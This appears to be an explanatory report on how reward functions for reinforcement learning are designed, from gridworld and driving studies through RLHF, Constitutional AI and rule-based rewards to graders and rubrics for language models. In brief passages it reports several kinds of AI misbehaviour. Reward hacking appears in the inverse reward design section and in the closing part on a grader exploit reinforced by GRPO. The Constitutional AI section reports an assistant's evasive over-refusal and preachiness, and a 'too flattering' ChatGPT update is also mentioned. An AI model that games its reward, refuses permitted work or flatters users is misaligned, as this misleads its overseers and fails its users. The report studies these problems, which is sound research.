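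The researchers also looked for overfitting among the participants, who had tried about four reward functions each. They retrained DDQN, PPO and A2C agents on every function a person had tried. They counted the person as having overfitted if an earlier function beat the submitted one, with at least one of these algorithms, by an average of four or more fed steps per run. Of the 22 participants who had tried several functions and whose final one was valid in the easiest layout, 15 (68%) had overfitted. P20, for example, tried a function that kept DDQN agents fed for about 28 of 200 steps, then submitted one that kept them fed for fewer than one.

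This evidence is weaker than that from the computer experiments. An earlier function had to beat the submitted one with only one of three algorithms, which gave it several chances. The test also didn't take into account the algorithm and settings the participant had chosen, so the results don't show whether participants overfitted or just submitted a worse function. When the researchers averaged over the three algorithms, 11 of 24 participants (46%) had overfitted.

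Overfitting a reward to one algorithm can make comparisons with other algorithms misleading. If a team tunes a reward using one algorithm and then tests a second algorithm on it, the second may do badly only because the reward suits the first. Booth and colleagues therefore recommend writing two versions of the reward, a fixed one that defines the task and another that the designer can adjust to suit the algorithm.

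### Nineteen papers on autonomous driving

The participants in the gridworld study were mostly students, but published reward functions contain the same kinds of errors. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving, most of them from leading conferences and journals, and examined ten in detail. They developed eight checks that a person can apply to a reward function, most of them without training an agent.

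| Check | What to look for | Result in the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for how to behave, not for outcomes | 13 of 19 clearly shaped the reward |
| Preference order | A worse run with a higher return than a better one | 7 of 9 scored a crash above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | A gamble with a higher return than a safe choice, at odds no sensible person would accept | All 9 accepted far too many crashes |
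| Learnable loopholes | Bad behaviour in trained agents that the reward encourages | None catastrophic |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes people care about that the reward leaves out | All 10 lacked at least one |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | Tuning the reward until the agent performs well | All 8 whose authors described their process |
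| Incomplete description | Missing details of the reward, discount factor, time step or end of a run | 9 of 10 left something out |

A reward function that fails any of the first five checks has a fault, while failing one of the last three is only a warning.

For the preference check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. They could calculate both returns for nine papers, and in seven of them the crash had the higher return. They calculated these returns without discounting, although nearly all the papers had used discounting in training.

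The risk check measures how often a car could crash before its expected return fell below that of staying parked. With the earlier reward of 10 for a successful drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash, five successful drives balance one crash. If the route is one kilometre long and crashes happen halfway, the reward favours driving as long as the car covers more than 5.5 kilometres per crash. Knox and colleagues calculated this distance for the nine papers and compared it with a rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. Even the strictest of the nine rewards favoured driving over parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers. One of the papers concerned a racing video game, where real safety standards do not apply.

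Knox and colleagues learned how the reward function was designed for only eight of the 19 papers they surveyed, by corresponding with the authors. In all eight cases, the designers wrote a weighted sum of terms and then changed the weights or terms by hand until the car drove acceptably. Knox and colleagues suspect that this kind of trial and error is widespread, but Booth and colleagues overstate the finding when they write that all of the surveyed publications used it.

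They still accept trial and error for tuning a shaping reward that the designer keeps separate from the true one, and when watching an agent changes the designer's mind about what the task metric should be. Trial and error may also explain why they found no disastrous loopholes, since a designer who watches the trained car will notice if it drives in circles. The designer is much less likely to notice that the reward makes a crash every few kilometres acceptable, because the car may not crash while the designer is looking.

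### Comparing a reward with a person's ranking

One way to catch such errors earlier is to have a person rank a few example runs and check whether the reward function ranks them in the same order. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* turns this comparison into a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A trajectory is the record of one run, and the score is a version of Kendall's τ that allows for ties:

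(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward function agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs that only the reward function ranks as tied, and Y is the number that only the person ranks as tied.

For example, the driving reward of 10, 0 and −50 ranks a gamble with a 10% chance of a crash above staying parked. A person would probably rank success first, then parking, then the gamble, then the crash. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs of options and disagree on one, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. A perfect score is 1, so the designer can tell that something is wrong without training an agent.

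The researchers tested the score on 11 practitioners, who had to choose one reward function from each pair for Hungry Thirsty on behalf of a domain expert. They first saw the expert's ranking of 12 runs, with video clips. Each then chose under three conditions: with only the two reward functions, with the score added, and with both the score and a chart of the rankings.

With only the reward functions, participants picked the better one 65% of the time, and six of the 11 did no better than chance. They were right 93% of the time with the score, and 95% with the score and chart. Reported mental workload fell from 3.2 to about 1.9 on a seven-point scale. Participants also seemed to decide faster, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

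An accuracy of 65% is low for people who had all done research in reinforcement learning, because most of the choices were between a reward that worked fairly well and one that hardly worked at all. In 11 of the 12 pairs, one function produced agents that ended up fed on about 30 to 50 of 200 steps, while the other produced agents fed on fewer than two. Three participants made no mistakes even without the score.

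However, the conditions favoured the score. The researchers ranked the runs using the task metric rather than a human expert, so the ranking had none of the inconsistencies of a person's judgement. They also did not count the time an expert would need to rank the runs. The score depends on which runs the person sees, and it can miss an error that affects only behaviour absent from those runs.

### Later evidence

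A brief search of work from 2024 to 2026 found no repeat of the 30-person study and no survey of practitioners larger than the one with 24. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) published the closest follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. They asked 11 practitioners with master's degrees or doctorates to set the eight weights of a reward function for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft should land between two flags. One of the researchers acted as the domain expert and judged pairs of video clips.

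Six of the eleven participants saw the alignment score after every change. Agents trained on these participants' final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the other five participants (p = 0.042 in a one-sided test). The standard error for those five was also 20 percentage points, which implies that one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never did, so the difference between the groups depends on a few people. Even with the score, participants changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 without it.

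The study extends the evidence beyond one gridworld, but it does not test the trial and error that most practitioners in the 2023 survey used. Participants could see the return their weights gave to each clip, but they could not train an agent and watch it. These studies also come from a small group of researchers. Knox or Stone co-authored the driving review, the 30-person study and both alignment studies.

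*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) provides more independent evidence, though it still cites Booth and colleagues for the claim that expert designers make mistakes. The researchers examined the rewards that come with the humanoid tasks in HumanoidBench. For walking and crawling, nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the available reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. There were only two raters, both co-authors. But the researchers also scripted two simple movements, hopping while facing backwards and rocking in place, and these earned about as much reward as the trained policies.

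## Rewards learned from human judgements and written principles

Even experts find it hard to choose the numbers in a reward function, but people can often show what they want or recognise it when they see it. In several methods, a person therefore supplies evidence about the goal, such as a demonstration, a choice between two answers or a written principle, and an algorithm fits a reward function to it. The algorithm does most of the second and third steps, computing a signal and setting its weights. People still decide what counts as success, though researchers may share that decision with paid labellers or, as in one experiment, with a thousand members of the public.

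### Learning a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with recordings of an expert and searches for a reward function that would make the expert's behaviour a good choice.

The difficulty is that many reward functions fit the same recordings. A function that gives zero everywhere makes all behaviour equally good, so it fits anything. Yu and colleagues describe two ways of choosing among the candidates. Early algorithms looked for the reward function under which the demonstrations beat every other policy by the widest margin. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which dates from 2008, assumes instead that the expert chooses better runs more often, but not always. The probability of a run τ is

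P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z,

where R(τ) is the total reward of the run, and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible runs, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a person steers a delivery robot to a gate ten times, nine times along a path and once across the lawn, and these are the only two routes. An engineer gives the reward function one weight, w, which applies when the robot crosses the grass, and leaves the algorithm to set its value from these runs. The algorithm starts with w = 0, which predicts that half of all runs will cross the grass. Only one in ten did, so the algorithm lowers w until the predicted share, exp(w)/(1 + exp(w)), is 0.1, at w ≈ −2.2.

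However, the engineer still had to include grass as a feature. If the person avoided the lawn only because it was wet, the learned weight on grass will be wrong on a dry day. Later versions fit a neural network instead of weights on a few chosen features. In the adversarial version, one network produces runs while a second learns to tell them apart from the expert's, and the algorithm extracts the reward from the second network. This removes the need to list features, but it is still ambiguous what the expert was trying to do.

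### Treating a written reward as evidence

Writing a reward function is also a human action, so an algorithm can draw conclusions from it in much the same way. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a hand-written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, given the situations the designer had in mind. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice writes a reward for a robot that has to cross dirt and grass to reach a target. She rewards speed and penalises grass, but leaves out lava because she doesn't expect any. A robot that takes her function literally may drive through lava.

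The algorithm considers many possible true rewards. For each one, it works out how well the behaviour produced by Alice's function in her training world would score. A high score makes it more likely that someone with that true reward would have written Alice's function:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × expected true return in the training world).

The number β represents how good the designer is at designing rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use several approximations, one of which connects β to inverse reinforcement learning. The algorithm computes how the robot would behave in the training world under Alice's function, then proceeds as if it had been given β demonstrations of that behaviour.

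The training world contains no lava, so Alice's reward function is explained equally well by a true reward of −10 or +10 for lava. The algorithm therefore stays uncertain about lava but learns something about grass.

A robot that is uncertain about the reward can still act unsafely if it maximises the expected return. Suppose each step has a reward of −1. The direct route takes six steps, two of them on lava, and a detour takes ten. If the algorithm assigns equal probability to −10, 0 and +10 as the extra reward for each lava step, the direct route has a return of −26, −6 or 14. The average is −6, which is higher than the detour's −10, so the robot goes through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their robot plan for the worst plausible reward instead. The worst case for the direct route is −26, so the robot takes the detour.

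In simulated grids, this robot entered lava less often than one that followed the written reward literally. It avoided lava reliably when it had a separate indicator for each type of terrain. It did less well when software first had to classify the terrain as dirt, grass or target, because the software could misclassify lava as the target. The method also helped with a simple form of reward hacking, in which two sensors gave matching readings in the training world but different readings later. The robot went to the target where the readings still matched.

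The researchers generated the written rewards for these tests themselves, without human designers. The method also assumes that the designer's function produces good behaviour in the situations the designer considered. In the study by Booth and colleagues, many functions worked in some layouts of food and water but failed in others, and this method could catch that kind of error. It would give wrong results if the function already failed in the layouts the designer had tested.

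Planning for the worst case also has a drawback, because the robot avoids everything unfamiliar. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it would even avoid a giant pot of gold. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes one remedy, in which the system asks the user about the states where it is most uncertain.

### Learning from comparisons

People can often judge a performance they could not give themselves. For example, it is hard to demonstrate a movement for a robot whose body is nothing like a human's, but easy to see which of two attempts looks better. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used such comparisons to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games.

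Their method relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns choices between pairs into scores. If a reward model gives video clips A and B total rewards of r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

A score gap of 0 predicts a 50% preference for A, a gap of 1 predicts 73%, a gap of 2 predicts 88% and a gap of 3 predicts 95%. In the same way, the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

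The algorithm fits the reward model by reducing the total error over all comparisons. The error for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. If the model scores A higher than B by 1, the error is 0.31 when the person chooses A and 1.31 when the person chooses B. Reducing the total error tends to raise the scores of clips that people chose and lower the scores of those they rejected. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip.

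The prediction depends only on the difference between scores, so comparisons cannot determine the zero point of the reward. The zero point matters when some runs last longer than others. Christiano and colleagues made all runs the same length, though for a different reason. Ending a run when the robot fell over would have revealed part of the task.

The formula also assumes that people almost never choose wrongly when the gap is large, but in practice they sometimes press the wrong key however obvious the answer is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. With this change, a gap of 1 predicts 71% instead of 73%, and the prediction never exceeds 95%. This accounts for random mistakes but not for a bias that labellers share. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for this kind of learning, also uses the Bradley-Terry model and warns that ignoring systematic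 bias in people's choices can lead to poor estimates of their preferences.

### What the contractors did in 2017

Three processes ran at the same time during training. The agent practised on the current reward model, software selected pairs of one- to two-second clips for a person to compare, and an algorithm refitted the reward model to all the comparisons so far. The software normally selected the pairs on which three reward models, each fitted to a different sample of the data, disagreed most. This should make each answer more informative, but on some tasks it made performance worse.

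The contractors who compared the clips did not need to understand reinforcement learning. Their instructions told them to choose the clip in which "better things happen" and explained what counted as better in each task. For a one-legged robot, moving to the right came first and height was the tiebreaker. Before judging a game, contractors had to play it for five minutes. The researchers still specified the goal, but in a sentence or two of English instead of in code.

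Each robot task took 700 comparisons, and each game took 5,500. Each comparison took three to five seconds, so the total work ranged from half an hour to five hours. The researchers estimated that training on a game cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage and $25 in computing.

On the robot tasks, agents that learned from people came close to agents trained on the true reward. Results on the games were more mixed. In *Q\*bert*, the agent that learned from people never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On a four-legged robot called Ant, people's choices worked better than those of a simulated labeller that always picked the clip with the higher true reward. The researchers had told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, so the instructions shaped the reward. Each result with human feedback comes from a single training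 run, and on two robot tasks one of the researchers compared the clips, so differences between individual tasks may be due to chance.

The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a task with no obvious reward function to write. They made the 900 comparisons themselves in under an hour.

Collecting all the comparisons at the start of training could produce strange results. One agent learned to avoid losing points in *Pong* but not to score any, so it played extremely long rallies. The comparisons covered only early play, so the reward model had learned only part of the goal. People therefore have to keep comparing clips as the agent's behaviour changes.

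Christiano and colleagues thank four contractors by name and others without naming them. They don't report how many contractors there were in total or how often the contractors agreed with each other.

### Forty labellers and their instructions

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used the same approach at OpenAI to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which answers requests instead of just continuing the text. They call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and they describe their labellers in unusual detail.

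The researchers hired about 40 contractors through the freelance platform Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Candidates took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked answers by quality and wrote replies to delicate requests. They also listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers had labelled the same material themselves and looked for candidates who agreed with them about 75% of the time or more. The test therefore favoured people who already shared the researchers' judgement.

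The researchers also wrote the labelling instructions, revised them during the project and answered questions in a shared chat room. They told labellers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when judging outputs to train the reward model. For the final evaluation, they asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because that was what the researchers really cared about.

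Labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each request. A ranking of nine answers gives 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 pairwise comparisons for fitting the Bradley-Terry formula. An algorithm fitted a reward model with 6 billion parameters to rankings for about 33,000 requests, many from OpenAI's customers. The reward model takes a request and an answer and returns a single number.

During reinforcement learning, the language model writes an answer y to a request x and receives

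r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)).

Here r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the language model gives this answer now, and π₀(y|x) is the probability before reinforcement learning began. If an answer has become 20 times as likely, the logarithm is about 3, and with β = 0.1 the penalty is about 0.3. The penalty is there to keep the language model close to where it started, because a reward model is unreliable for answers very different from those the labellers saw. The labellers did not choose the size of this penalty or the form of the reward.

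The labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, who took no screening test and supplied no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time, so there is no sign that screening made judgements more consistent. To test whether the reward model had learned only the tastes of particular people, the researchers divided the labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the labellers they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the remaining group with 69.6%. The models' predictions therefore carried over fairly well to new labellers, but the groups all came from the same two suppliers.

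To save money, only one contractor judged most comparisons. Where labellers would have disagreed, the data usually contain only one of their opinions.

Of the 19 InstructGPT labellers who answered a survey about themselves, about 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and roughly three-quarters were under 35. Ouyang and colleagues say that the model reflects the preferences of its labellers, the researchers who instructed them and the customers whose requests the labellers judged, but do not claim that any of these groups was the right one to ask.

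Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons, and labellers who had supplied no training data had similar preferences. But both groups judged the answers against OpenAI's description of a good answer, so the comparisons did not directly measure what users preferred.

### Biases that labellers pass on

A reward model averages out some of labellers' random mistakes but learns their consistent ones. For example, InstructGPT sometimes gives several possible answers to a simple question that has one clear answer. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this is partly because they told labellers to reward answers that admitted uncertainty.

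Anthropic had a similar problem with refusals. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) reports that the company's crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, and that the resulting assistant often refused to discuss controversial subjects. Once a user had asked something objectionable, it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. When Anthropic later compared models, it told workers to prefer an answer that explained the assistant's objection over an equally harmless one that avoided the question. Under these instructions, the assistant trained on the old judgements scored worse for harmlessness as its training went on, probably because it was becoming more evasive.

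Labellers can also lack information that their instructions don't give. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at OpenAI in which some labellers favoured answers about self-harm that gave the number of an American suicide hotline, which would not help users elsewhere. The paper does not report how often this happened. It notes that correcting such a preference often means relabelling data or collecting more, which is slow and expensive. Users have biases too, and in 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had become too flattering.

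### A model judge and sixteen principles

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic replaced the labellers' judgements about harm with those of a language model. People wrote a short list of principles, called a constitution, and the model applied it. Bai and colleagues think developers cannot avoid choosing some principles for an AI system, even if those principles stay hidden. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate a written constitution more easily than the opaque choices of crowdworkers.

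The method has two stages. In the first, a model trained only to be helpful answers a harmful request, then criticises its answer according to a principle and rewrites it. After several rounds, an algorithm trains a new model to imitate the revised answers. This stage uses no reward, but it gives reinforcement learning a better starting point.

In the second stage, the new model writes two answers to each request, and software shows the judge the conversation, one principle and the answers labelled A and B. Under one principle, the better answer is the one that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. Software then reads the judge's probabilities for "A" and "B" as the next word and rescales them to add up to 1. A result of 0.8 for A is recorded as 80% of a vote for A and 20% of a vote for B. An algorithm then fits a reward model to these comparisons, as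 it does with comparisons made by people.

The constitution had 16 principles on harmlessness, and software picked one at random for each comparison. Training the reward model on judgements made under many principles gave more robust scores than using a single principle. Bai and colleagues chose the principles for research in what they call a "fairly ad hoc" way, and recommended that a larger group of stakeholders redevelop them.

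People still supplied about 43% of the comparisons used to train the reward model. They made 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness, and the judge made 182,831 of harmlessness. Crowdworkers also wrote more than 42,000 of the requests meant to provoke harmful answers.

In tests with crowdworkers, the assistant trained with the judge was more harmless than one trained entirely on human comparisons. But Bai and colleagues had told these crowdworkers to mark down evasive answers, and the human comparisons came from an earlier period when workers rewarded such answers. Some of the advantage probably comes from better instructions rather than from replacing people with a model.

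### Errors that come from the judge

Letting the judge reason in writing before it chose made it more accurate but also overconfident, because it usually ended by stating a firm choice. Its probabilities were then close to 0 or 1, and the assistant trained on them learned to give more extreme answers. The researchers therefore limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. This kept the judge's choice but reduced the Bradley-Terry reward gap for a 98% judgement from 3.9 to 0.4.

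Too much training on the judge's preferences also made the assistant overly harsh towards people who asked harmful questions, or made it add stock reassurances to most of its replies. In one example, it answered a question about racial superiority and then told the user "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." Bai and colleagues rewrote some of the principles to discourage accusatory answers and thought this helped, but they did not measure the effect.

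Model judges can also favour an answer because of its length or position. A developer can check for position bias by asking the judge again with the answers swapped. If the judge gives an answer 80% when it comes first and 60% when it comes second, the average of 70% is a fairer estimate. Asking twice doubles the computing and does not correct a preference for long answers.

### From principles to yes-or-no questions

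A principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" leaves the judge to decide what counts as harmful. Mu and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to enforce a more detailed policy on which requests to refuse and in what tone. They found that language models were more accurate when asked one specific question at a time than when asked to apply a whole policy. So they broke the policy into true-or-false statements, such as "the response contains a short apology", and had a model judge estimate the probability that each was true.

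The reward adds these estimates, each with a weight, to the score from an ordinary reward model trained on helpfulness:

total reward = reward model's score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …,

where φ₁ is the probability that the first statement is true and w₁ is its weight. Suppose a user asks for something the model should refuse, and the weights are 1 for an apology, 2 for a clear refusal, −3 for judgemental language and −5 for complying. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

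| Answer | Apology | Refusal | Judgemental | Complies | Reward model's score | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | −1 | 1.6 |
| Preachy refusal | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | −1 | −0.8 |
| Harmful help | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | −2 |

The reward model alone scores the harmful answer highest because it was trained only on judgements of helpfulness. Adding the rules gives the polite refusal the highest total. If the weight for complying were −1 instead of −5, the harmful answer would still have the highest total. A correct set of rules can therefore fail if the weights are too small in magnitude.

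An algorithm sets these weights, rather than a person. Researchers write rules that classify combinations of statements as ideal, less good or unacceptable, and a language model writes sample answers of each kind. The algorithm then fits the weights so that the rewards rank the answers correctly. Afterwards the researchers check the combined reward and change the fitting procedure if necessary.

To tune the judge's instructions, the researchers labelled 518 answers themselves. The accuracy of the judge depended heavily on its size:

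| Size of judge | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Extra small | 44% |
| Small | 68% |
| Medium | 75% |
| Large | 94% |

The smallest judge did worse than a coin toss, and even the largest was wrong about one statement in 16 on average. The researchers had tuned the largest judge's instructions on the same 518 answers used to test it, so its accuracy on new answers may be lower.

The researchers measured the trained models with an F1 score, which is high only when a model is both safe and willing to answer harmless requests. The model trained with the rule-based reward scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for the one trained on human safety judgements, mainly because it refused fewer harmless requests. A model trained only on helpfulness scored 95.8, so the human safety data had lowered the score, and the rules had raised it by only 1.3 points.

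Mu and colleagues assume that "relevant stakeholders" have already agreed on the policy, and do not study how to design one. Both companies now publish documents of this kind. OpenAI first published its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, in 2024. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its earlier list of principles with a much longer constitution, whose main author, Amanda Askell, also co-wrote the 2022 paper. Outsiders can read in these documents what a company says it wants, but they cannot work out what reward a particular answer would receive, because that also depends on the judge, the weights and any rubrics for individual tasks.

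### Principles chosen by the public

In the methods above, employees of an AI company wrote the principles. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked the public to write them instead. The researchers were from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population in age, gender, income and region. The researchers excluded people who had never heard of generative AI.

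Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation, and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers supplied 21 starting statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that such a process is a kind of majority rule. Huang and colleagues tried to limit this with a measure called group-aware consensus. Software sorted participants into two groups by voting pattern, then multiplied the shares of each group that agreed with a statement. If 90% of one group and 50% of the other agree, the score is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. If the first group is twice as large as the second, about 77% of all participants support the statement, but it still fails because the cutoff was 0.723. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74 and passes.

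The measure protects only minorities that form their own group. If there are two groups, a 5% minority that votes differently from everyone else on one issue would hardly affect the score.

The public supplied most of the content, but researchers also made many decisions after the vote. They set the cutoff so that the public constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. They merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions for a judge, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". During moderation, they removed a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because they judged that the model couldn't do this.

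About half the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described good behaviour than bad behaviour to avoid.

The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model with the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. The two were almost equal in general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%), and human raters found them about equally helpful. Their harm ratings differed by 22 points on the scale used for chess, so raters would choose one model over the other about 53% of the time. It is unclear which model did better, because a higher score means more harmless in the paper's text but is labelled as harmfulness in its table.

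When the researchers asked both models whether the moon landing was faked, the model with the public constitution explained the evidence that it was real, while the other declined to answer. On a test of political opinions, the public model's answers were two to three percentage points less representative of Americans across the political spectrum. The researchers think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often, so following the public's wish for impartiality may make a model's answers less representative of the public.

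Participants voted on principles one at a time and had no say in how to resolve conflicts between them, which Huang and colleagues left to the model. They also had no direct way to measure how closely either model followed its constitution. According to *C3AI* (2025), earlier research had found that a few general principles can make a model fairly harmless and that specific ones give finer control over its behaviour, but nobody had investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle in its constitution.

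## Who builds the graders and rubrics that train language models

Many of the rewards that train current language models come from graders written for individual tasks. Software engineers usually build the environment the model works in and the code that scores its work. Outside programming and mathematics, a domain expert on a temporary contract often decides what a good answer must contain. The AI company training the model chooses which kinds of tasks to commission, runs the training, and decides whether to buy more tasks.

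### From a task to a score

In early 2026, Barber and Denain collected the views of 18 people in this industry for the research institute Epoch AI, nine in calls and nine in writing. The 18 worked at start-ups that build RL environments, at the largest AI companies and at smaller model developers.

In Barber and Denain's description, a task starts with a prompt that tells the model what to achieve. The RL environment determines which actions the model can take, such as running code or clicking a button, and what happens after each one. A grader scores the attempt when it ends, and a training algorithm makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. The four-legged robot in the 2026 Go1 study received a reward at every step, whereas a language model may write tens of thousands of words and run dozens of commands before it receives a score.

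One training environment imitates the Airbnb website. The model has to click through the site to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city on certain dates, and the grader checks its final answer. The engineers who build the copy influence the reward even if they don't work on the grader. If their price filter is broken, the model may learn to work around a fault that the real site doesn't have. One researcher at an AI company complained that many such copies are too buggy to be useful.

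### A coding task graded by tests

Suppose a software library wrongly rejects 29 February 2000 as a date. The prompt describes the problem. The environment is a container, a sealed-off copy of a computer system, holding the library from before the bug fix. The model can read and edit the files and run commands. The grader then runs 3 tests that failed before the fix and should now pass, and 120 that passed before and should still pass. The score is 1 if all 123 pass and 0 otherwise.

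One attempt might make the library accept 29 February in every year. It would pass the three new tests but fail an old one for 1900, which was not a leap year, so it would score 0. This reward is verifiable because code checks the result and no one has to judge it.

The people who wrote these tests often didn't know they would be used as rewards. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) explains how a project called SWE-rebench turns past changes to public software into tasks. It starts with about 450,000 changes that programmers proposed to 30,000 projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Software keeps the accepted changes that solved a clearly described problem and included tests. A language model works out how to install each project, and the tests run with and without the programmer's fix. A task is kept if at least one test fails without the fix, all the failing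 tests pass with it, and nothing else breaks. This leaves 21,336 tasks, fewer than 5% of the original changes.

Another project, SWE-smith, makes tasks by damaging working code. A language model inserts a subtle error, or a simple program flips a condition or deletes a loop, and the code's existing tests become the grader. Kourabi and Patel infer that the leading AI companies probably combine both methods. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub to train its V3.2 model.

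Tests cover only part of what programmers value. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees pointed out that many solutions may pass the same tests while some are much better designed. A grader that returns 1 for all of them doesn't train the model to produce the better designs.

### A medical question graded by a rubric

Developers use rubrics to grade medical advice because no program can run tests on it. *HealthBench* (2025), by Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI, describes rubrics that 262 physicians wrote for 5,000 health conversations. The physicians gave each criterion between −10 and 10 points. A language model judges which criteria an answer meets, and software adds up the points and divides by the highest total possible.

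The rubric below follows the same format, but its criteria and points are invented for illustration. A parent says that a two-month-old baby has a temperature of 38.5°C and asks how much ibuprofen to give.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get urgent medical care | 10 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Advises against ibuprofen at this age | 7 | Yes | No | Yes |
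| Lists warning signs, such as trouble breathing | 5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Asks how well the baby is feeding | 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gives a dose of ibuprofen | −8 | No | Yes | No |
| Score | out of 25 | 20/25 = 0.80 | 7/25 = 0.28 | 15/25 = 0.60 |

Answer C never tells the parent to get medical care, which is probably the most important advice, but it scores more than twice as much as answer B because it meets three lesser criteria. If urgent care were worth 20 points (more than HealthBench allows), B would score 17/35, or 0.49, and C would score 15/35, or 0.43. B would then rank higher, even though it recommends a drug the baby should not have. A physician has to decide which mistake is worse, and the weights put that decision into the reward.

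The person who writes a rubric therefore does the first and third of the five steps for a single question, by deciding what counts as success and how much each part is worth. The model judge turns the criteria into a signal. The AI company does the fourth step when it trains a model on thousands of these rubrics together, so a physician who wrote one normally never sees what behaviour a particular weight produced.

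### Why a task must be neither too hard nor too easy

A correct grader can still be useless for training. Many developers train language models with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that DeepSeek's researchers published in 2024. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and the algorithm compares each score with the others. An attempt's advantage is

A = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores.

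The standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are. The algorithm makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

If the model makes 64 attempts and only one succeeds, the average score is 1/64, or about 0.016, and the standard deviation is about 0.124. The success has an advantage of (1 − 0.016)/0.124, or about +7.9. Each of the 63 failures has an advantage of about −0.13, and the 64 advantages sum to zero.

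| Successes in 64 attempts | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +7.94 | −0.13 |
| 3 | +4.51 | −0.22 |
| 32 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 45 | +0.65 | −1.54 |
| 63 | +0.13 | −7.94 |
| 64 | 0 | none |

If every attempt at a task fails or every attempt succeeds, all the scores equal the average and the model learns nothing from the task. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a minimum pass rate of 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. With a pass rate of 2%, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or about 73%. The chance is about 15% with eight attempts and 92% with 128.

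A rare success has a large effect on training, so it is important that the success is real. If the only passing attempt exploited a fault in the grader, the algorithm reinforces the exploit with the full +7.9.

Rubric scores raise a different problem, because dividing by the standard deviation can make small differences count as much as large ones. Four attempts with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 have advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, and so do four attempts with scores of 0.39, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.41. If the second group's scores differ only because the judge is slightly inconsistent, the model is learning from noise.

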